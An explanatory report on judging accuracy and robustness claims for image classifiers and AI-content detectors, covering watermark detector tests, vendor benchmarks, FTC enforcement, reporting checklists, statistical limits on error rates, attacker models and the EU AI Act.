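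A watermark detector can produce false positives, although Engadget also reasons that checking for a watermark should eliminate them. The detector has to pick out a faint signal in noisy data, so it has a threshold like any other classifier. In an invented scheme, the generator hides 64 binary digits in each picture and the detector reports a watermark when at least 50 of them match. Each digit has a 50% chance of matching in an unmarked photograph, so the detector would wrongly flag about 3.5 such photographs per million. If heavy cropping damages marked pictures so that the detector reads each digit correctly only 75% of the time, it finds the watermark in only about a third of them. Lowering the threshold to 44 matches would raise that to about 90%, but it would also flag one unmarked photograph in 500.

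Meta states on its website that its detector recognises pictures from its own generator, Muse Image, even after cropping. Vyas and Davis (2026), in *Meta AI image detector fails to identify some of its own cropped AI images*, reported a test of this by Reuters in July 2026. Reuters generated 40 pictures, and the detector verified all of them. When Reuters cropped them to between about a third and a half of their original size, the detector failed to verify 55%. With 40 pictures the margin of error is about 15 points, so the true failure rate for crops like these could be anywhere from 40% to 70%, but even 40% contradicts an unqualified claim about cropped pictures. Meta replied, in the text that NDTV carried, that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping may destroy the signal, which is a more limited claim than the one on its website.

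False alarms can do more damage than missed detections, because they discredit genuine photographs. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found five pictures shared by politicians that SynthID Detector labelled as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who had posted them said they were not. In response, Google added an "Unsure" result to the tool. The five results are probably false positives, but the evidence is the posters' word, and a phone app may have retouched a picture without its owner thinking of that as AI. Five cases also can't give an error rate. But unless all five politicians were mistaken about their own pictures, the cases show that a watermark check can raise a false alarm.

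An audit also has to test the route that people actually use to reach the detector. Before the public site opened, most people reached SynthID by asking Gemini, Google's chatbot. In January 2026 The Intercept (2026) submitted the same image, posted by the White House, three times. Gemini first reported that the image carried Google's watermark, but in the third test it reported that Google's AI had not made the image. In July, Schenk (2026) described in *Warning* how Lead Stories, another fact-checking organisation, received contradictory answers about the same video file. Either the detector or the chatbot that passes on its result could have caused these contradictions, but the difference hardly matters to the user.

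Vendors sometimes make outside testing difficult. Engadget reports that the new site allows around ten checks a day, to stop people from using its answers to work out how to remove the watermark. The precaution is sensible, but at that rate a single account would need more than four months to submit as many pictures as Buolamwini and Gebru did. Meta's detector has had little outside testing so far, according to the EBU, the association of European public broadcasters.

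### A vendor's "independent" benchmark

Without outside audits, customers often have to rely on the vendor's own tests. AI or Not (2026), a company that sells a detector of generated content, announced the results of "an independent benchmark" on faked X-rays in May 2026. The pictures came from researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, who had published a study of such fakes in *Radiology*, but AI or Not ran the test itself, on its own product. It describes the test as blinded because its staff uploaded the pictures without labels and scored the answers afterwards. This guards against some mistakes, but the company can still choose which results to announce.

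The detector flagged 100% of the fakes and 7.8% of the authentic X-rays, and the company put its overall accuracy at 95%. All the fakes came from GPT-4o, so the 100% is evidence only about that generator. The test did not include fakes from RoentGen, a program made specifically for medical images, which the Mount Sinai researchers had also used. The announcement compares the detector with radiologists who identified 41% of the fakes, but those radiologists did not know that any of the images were fake. Once told, they reached about 75%, which is the fairer comparison and still well below 95%.

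The company did not state in its announcement how many X-rays it tested. The smallest number of authentic X-rays that would give the reported 92.21% correct is 77, with six false alarms. If the company tested 77, the true false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 4% and 16%. The 95% overall accuracy fits the other two figures only if roughly 64% of the pictures were authentic. With that mix, about 88% of the detector's alarms would be correct.

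An insurer would see a very different mix. Suppose 1% of the X-rays submitted with claims are fake, and 10,000 arrive. By the formula for the share of positive calls that are correct, the result is

0.01 × 1 / (0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.078) = 0.115

The detector flags all 100 fakes and about 772 of the 9,900 authentic X-rays, so only about 11% of its alarms are right. That share would be about 20% if the false positive rate were 4%, and about 6% if it were 16%. The detector could still be useful for choosing which X-rays an expert should examine, since it would reduce 10,000 pictures to fewer than 900. Using it as the sole reason to accuse a patient of fraud would be indefensible. A buyer can't tell from "95% accuracy" or "100% detection" which of these two uses the product is fit for.

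In July, the same company ran a second test (AI or Not, 2026), comparing its detector with Meta's on 205 pictures, all from Meta's generator. Of the 102 that staff had cropped or otherwise altered, AI or Not's detector identified 98.0% and Meta's 35.3%. The test included no genuine photographs, so it gives no false positive rate, and a program that answered "AI" to everything would have scored 100%. The result for Meta's tool is more informative. It is consistent with Reuters' finding that cropping causes many misses, and the subject of the picture may also matter, since the tool recognised 62.0% of the altered portraits, food and objects but only 9.6% of the landscapes and other scenes.

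### When a regulator asks for the evidence

In December 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, brought a case against IntelliVision, a Californian company whose facial recognition software is used in home security systems. IntelliVision had advertised that the software had one of the highest accuracy rates on the market and zero gender or racial bias. It had also claimed that the software was trained on millions of faces and could not be fooled by a photograph or video of a person.

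The FTC alleged that IntelliVision did not have the evidence for these claims. According to the complaint, the company had trained the software on pictures of about 100,000 people and on variants of those pictures created by a program. Variants can help a network handle a new angle or dimmer light, but they add no new faces. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government laboratory, had tested algorithms from many companies, and IntelliVision's were not among the hundred best. The error rates of IntelliVision's algorithms also differed by sex and region of birth. The FTC considered the company's evidence on photographs and videos insufficient for a claim that nobody could trick the system.

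IntelliVision settled, so no court ruled on the allegations. The order, which the FTC made final in January 2025, forbids the company to misrepresent how accurate its software is, how well it performs for people of different sexes, ethnicities and skin tones, or how well it detects spoofing. It sets no minimum accuracy, but the company must have competent and reliable testing to support any claim on these subjects before making it. The company must also document the tests, including their dates and methods, the number and source of the pictures, the number of different people in them and any technique used to alter them. An auditor with those records would have immediately noticed the difference between millions of faces and 100,000 people.

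In April 2025, the FTC applied the same reasoning to a detector for text rather than images. Workado had advertised its tool for recognising AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that the company had built the underlying model for academic writing, and that the tool was right 53% of the time in an independent test on general text.

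## What a credible capability report contains

The records the FTC requires IntelliVision to keep cover much of what any capability report should contain. A good report lets a stranger work out which pictures to collect to test its claim, what score to expect and what result would prove the claim wrong. The table lists what the report needs to state and the error each item helps to catch.

| Item | What the report states | Error it catches |
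|---|---|---|
| Claim and intended images | What the model recognises, in which pictures, for what use and at what threshold | A narrow result sold as a broad ability |
| Training and test data | Where both came from, and how the team looked for duplicates and shared patients or scenes | Leakage and memorised answers |
| Testers | Who chose the images, ran the test and paid for it, on which version and date | Selective reporting, or a score for a version no longer on sale |
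| Uncertainty | The number of independent images and a confidence interval | A lucky score |
| Results by group | Errors and number of images for each group | Failures hidden inside a good average |
| Simple baseline | The score of a trivial method on the same images | A task that is easier than it looks |
| Negative control | The score with the relevant evidence removed | Shortcuts |
| External data | The score on images from places that supplied no training data | An ability tied to one source |
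| Adversary, if the claim includes robustness | The attacker's goal, knowledge and permitted changes, and the attacks tried | A high score from a weak search |
| Known failures | Examples of wrong answers, and pictures the model should not be used on | Use beyond what the evidence supports |

Developers can usually add a simple baseline with little effort. If 90% of the test pictures show healthy skin, always answering "healthy" scores 90%, so a classifier's 92% is less impressive than it sounds. A stricter baseline uses simple information such as the patient's age or the picture's average colour. If this baseline scores close to the classifier, the task may be easy or the data may contain a shortcut.

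None of these items can substitute for another. External images can contain the same shortcut as the training images, as may have happened with the patient's sex in the two COVID-19 collections. A negative control that covers the lungs in an X-ray also covers any chest drain, so a classifier that relied on the drain would still pass the control.

### How many images a claim needs

The usual formula for the margin of error breaks down when a classifier makes no mistakes. It gives a margin of zero, whether the test used ten images or ten thousand. The tester can instead ask how high the true error rate e could be and still produce such a clean result 5% of the time. The chance of n independent images without an error is (1 − e)ⁿ, so the limit is the solution of

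(1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small e the logarithm of 1 − e is about −e. The 95% upper limit on the error rate is therefore

e ≈ 3 / n

If a classifier makes no errors on a test, the upper limit on its error rate, at 95% confidence, is about 3 divided by the number of images. An error-free test on 300 images therefore supports a claim of "under 1%", and one on 3,000 images supports "under 0.1%". With one error the 3 becomes about 4.7, and with two it becomes about 6.3, so one error in 300 images raises the limit to 1.6%.

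A classifier that satisfies the claim can still fail the test. If its true error rate is 0.5%, it has only a 22% chance of classifying 300 images without an error (0.995³⁰⁰). A developer who expects occasional errors needs a larger test, and should set its size in advance rather than stop when the error count looks good.

The images also have to be independent. Suppose a test has 300 photographs of 30 patients, ten of each, and the classifier tends to be right or wrong about all ten photographs of the same patient. The test then provides little more evidence than 30 independent images would, so a result with no errors supports only an error rate under about 10%. The same calculation applies to each group separately. If only 30 of 300 unrelated patients have darker skin, an error-free test supports an error rate under 1% overall but only under 10% for patients with darker skin. Neither limit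 applies to images from a different source.

### What the reporting guidelines cover

Several groups have listed what developers or researchers should report. A model card is a short document that a developer publishes with a model. For medical imaging, *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti, 2024) updates a widely used 2020 list with help from a panel of doctors, AI scientists, journal editors and statisticians. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) covers clinical prediction models, and *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) covers tests of how accurately a program diagnoses disease. *REFORMS* (2023) is a checklist for research in any scientific field that uses machine learning. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini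 and colleagues, 2019) gives a checklist for robustness claims.

| Guideline | Used for | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Model cards | Published models of any kind | Intended use, training data, evaluation results, limitations |
| CLAIM, 2024 update | AI in medical imaging | 44 items, including data sources, sample size, uncertainty, external testing and analysis of failures |
| TRIPOD+AI | Clinical prediction models | How researchers built and evaluated the model, whether with regression or machine learning |
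| STARD-AI | Diagnostic accuracy studies | 18 new or modified items added to an older checklist, covering datasets, the AI test and fairness |
| REFORMS | Research using machine learning | 32 items on common causes of error, such as data leakage |
| Carlini and colleagues' checklist | Defences against adversarial perturbations | A precise description of the attacker, adaptive attacks, ordinary accuracy and results at several budgets |

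CLAIM comes closest to the full list for a medical classifier. Pictures of the same patient should not appear in more than one part of the data, and authors should identify the groups of patients for whom the model worked best and worst. They should also describe the funders' role and state whether the researchers were independent of them. Tejani and colleagues discourage the word "validation", which can mean either tuning a model or testing it, and recommend "internal testing" and "external testing". They prefer "reference standard" to "ground truth" because the labels experts assign may be uncertain.

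However, none of CLAIM's 44 items specifically requires a negative control or a trivial baseline. Authors who did no external testing can also satisfy the relevant item by noting and justifying the omission.

### How well people follow them

Two studies of model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, differ on how often the cards include evaluation results. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed 32,111 cards and found that developers most often left out the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found evaluation metrics in over 90% of the cards it examined, but it covered only 100. Its sample is also more recent, and a card can include a score without describing the test behind it. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) found that model documentation was often vague. These studies cover many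 kinds of model, so their percentages may not hold for image classifiers.

*Adherence to the Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (2025) combined assessments of 421 studies against the original 2020 checklist. The median study reported 68% of the items that applied to it. Eleven items were each missing from at least half of the studies. They included some of the most important for judging a claim: how the researchers chose the sample size, the uncertainty of the results, the patients' characteristics and an analysis of the errors.

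Compliance with the CLAIM checklist was higher after it came out than before, but showed no significant upward trend in the following years. The checklist may have helped, although reporting could have improved for other reasons. The percentages also depend on how readers judge whether a paper fulfils an item, and of the 28 reviews that used several readers, only 3 measured how well they agreed.

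*Reporting of prognostic clinical prediction models based on machine learning methods* found that cancer studies reported machine-learning prognostic models poorly by the standards of the original TRIPOD. STARD-AI appeared only in September 2025, so it is too early to judge its effect. *Reporting of Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Pathology Abstracts* (McGenity, Bossuyt and Treanor, 2022) cites evidence that reporting guidelines can make papers more complete, especially when researchers know about them.

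### A full checklist and a weak test

A study can report a weak test thoroughly. *Artificial Intelligence for Radiographic Diagnosis of Peri-Implantitis* reviewed classifiers that look for disease around dental implants. The studies reported between 67.5% and 82.5% of the items on the CLAIM checklist, but none had tested its model on external data and only one justified its sample size. The percentage gives every item equal weight, so describing the software carefully can offset a missing external test in the score. Tejani and colleagues note that CLAIM was never meant as a scoring system.

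Authors can also tick a checklist item without doing what it requires. A revised version of *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) goes through the main items of the checklist in Carlini and colleagues' *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. Under "State a precise threat model", the entry lists things the defence lacks, such as a detector, but does not give the attacker's goal or budget. Carlini and colleagues warn that the items are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation, and that following them blindly will probably do harm.

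A checklist is still useful to a reader who treats it as a list of questions. For example, a reader learns little from the percentages in the dental review, but can learn from the item on external data that these classifiers have not been tested in other clinics.

### Describing the attacker

A robustness claim has to describe the attacker as well as the budget. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a report for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), provides terms for describing attackers. It classifies attacks by whether the goal is to make a system unavailable, make it give wrong answers or extract private information. It also lists six attacker capabilities, such as altering the pictures a classifier receives, altering its training data or sending it queries. The attacker's knowledge ranges from "white-box" (everything about the system)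 to "black-box" (little or nothing).

With this vocabulary, a developer could write: "We assume an attacker who knows all the weights, can change each colour value by up to 4/255, and wants any wrong label. The attacks we tried succeeded on 38% of test pictures." The figures are invented. A reader can tell from this statement that the claim does not cover stickers or tampering with the training data.

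An attacker who controls some of the training data can plant a backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment in which researchers added a small patch to some training pictures and changed the labels of those pictures to a class they chose. The trained network then assigned that class to any picture with the patch. Ordinary test pictures lack the patch, so testing on them would not reveal the backdoor.

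The assumed attacker should also resemble the people who might attack the product. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study of 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages had marked as uncertain. The researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them, which attackers had made with simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring instead of a gradient search. High robust accuracy against tiny pixel changes would be little evidence that the detector could withstand these attacks.

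The NIST report is voluntary and sets no legal standard. ISO/IEC 24029, an international series on the robustness of neural networks, focuses on methods of assessment. Part 1 (2021) surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods, and Part 2 (2023) covers formal methods, which use mathematical proof. A developer who follows the series still has to report the budget and the results.

### Accuracy and robustness in the EU AI Act

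The European Union's AI Act makes some of this a legal duty for "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices and some uses of face recognition. As adopted in 2024, Article 15 requires these systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. The provider must state the system's level of accuracy and the metric used to measure it in the instructions for use. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures against poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes.

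Article 15 sets no minimum accuracy and does not define what counts as appropriate. A declared figure of 95% is useful to a buyer only if the provider also describes the test images.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them. The law firm Cooley reports that the regulation came into force on 27 July 2026. According to the trade association Leaseurope, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. A classifier sold as a medical device would probably come under the later date. The amendment also links the cybersecurity requirement to the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products. That provision applies from 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation aligning AI Act cybersecurity requirement*.

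### Private and public test sets

If a test set is public, developers may train on it, even by accident. Keeping the images and labels secret makes this much less likely, but also stops outsiders from checking them. Volkov and colleagues found that about 12% of ImageNet's validation labels were wrong, which was possible only because anyone can look at the pictures. In a secret test set, such mistakes could keep lowering the scores of models that gave correct answers. Outsiders also couldn't notice a shortcut, such as real and fake pictures being saved in different file formats.

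Keeping test images secret becomes less effective with repeated testing, because a team that submits 100 versions of a model and keeps the best can overfit to images it has never seen. If the model runs only on the vendor's servers, the tester has to send the images there, and the vendor could keep them.

A sensible compromise is to have an independent organisation hold the private set and limit the number of submissions. It can publish its instructions for collecting and labelling the images, and release a random sample for outsiders to check. If they check 300 labels and find no mistakes, the 3/n rule puts the share of wrong labels in the whole set below about 1%. The organisation can publish the full set after retiring it. Testing the same model on a public set as well may reveal contamination, although a lower private score can also mean the private pictures are harder, as happened with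 ImageNet-V2.

### Tests run by critics

A critic's report of a failure is also a claim and needs the same scrutiny. The original label must still be correct for the altered picture, which the critic can check by showing the picture to people. The critic also needs a control, such as the second meadow in the test with pasted cows, for side effects of the alteration. Critics have made mistakes of this kind. Alavi's program at first accepted some meaningless edits as shortcuts, and the mirage score does not account for guessing.

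Critics can also report selectively. Suppose a critic tests a reliable classifier with 20 unrelated alterations to the pictures, each with a 5% chance of producing an apparent failure by luck. The chance of at least one apparent failure is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Critics should therefore report every alteration they tried and repeat the striking ones on new pictures. A few confirmed failures are enough to refute the claim that a classifier "never makes a mistake", but not to estimate its error rate.

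### Rewriting a claim about skin cancer

Imagine a company that advertises an app that "recognises skin cancer better than doctors". The slogan does not specify the type of cancer, the pictures, the doctors or the meaning of "better". An app that labelled every spot as cancer would miss fewer cancers than any doctor, so it would meet the claim on one reading. A testable version might be:

> Version 3.2 of the app, at its standard threshold, detects a larger share of melanomas than family doctors who examine the same adults, and raises no more false alarms. This applies to spots that a family doctor has chosen to investigate, photographed through a dermatoscope (a lighted magnifying lens) at clinics that supplied no training images. We have not tested other skin cancers, phone photographs or deliberately altered pictures.

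The test needs reliable diagnoses. A biopsy can settle most cases, but doctors do not remove every harmless-looking spot. A test limited to biopsied spots would leave out melanomas that the doctors failed to suspect, where the app could be most useful. The company therefore has to follow up the other patients, perhaps for a year.

Suppose it collects 5,000 spots from different patients, and 200 turn out to be melanomas. The doctors find 170 of these and the app finds 190. They agree on 164, so the app alone finds 26 and the doctors alone find 6. With b = 26, c = 6 and n = 200, the difference is (b − c)/n, or 10 percentage points, and its margin of error is

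1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = 5.4 percentage points

The app's advantage is therefore probably between about 5 and 15 points. The true interval is somewhat wider, because each doctor judges many spots and some doctors are better than others. The app also flags 960 of the 4,800 harmless spots, while the doctors flag 1,200. These results would support the rewritten claim, even though only about one in six of the app's alarms is a melanoma (190 of 1,150).

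They would not yet show how the app reaches its answers or whether it works equally well for everyone. The company would need further tests:

| Test | Result that would cast doubt on the claim |
|---|---|
| Predict melanoma from age, body site and the spot's diameter, without a picture | The simple method does about as well as the app |
| Cover the spot but leave the surrounding skin, rulers and pen marks | The app still does clearly better than the simple method |
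| Add pen marks to harmless spots, with marks elsewhere on the picture as a control | Marks beside the spot produce many more alarms |
| Report each clinic, camera and skin type separately | The advantage disappears in some of them |
| Have an outside team repeat the study with new patients | The advantage does not recur |

The app's AUC may stay above 0.5 when the spot is covered, because the surrounding skin can reveal age and sun damage, which are related to the real risk of melanoma. The simple method gives a fairer comparison.

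The company may have to narrow its claim because of the results by skin type. If only 20 of the 200 melanomas are on darker skin and the app finds all 20, it could still miss up to about 14% of such cases. The company would have to collect more cases or state that it doesn't know how well the app works for these patients.

The claim that the app is better than the doctors also depends on the interval. If the interval for the app's advantage had run from −3 to 9 points, the company could not have claimed that the app was better. It could have claimed that the app was about as good only if it had decided before the test that missing 3% more of the melanomas would be acceptable.
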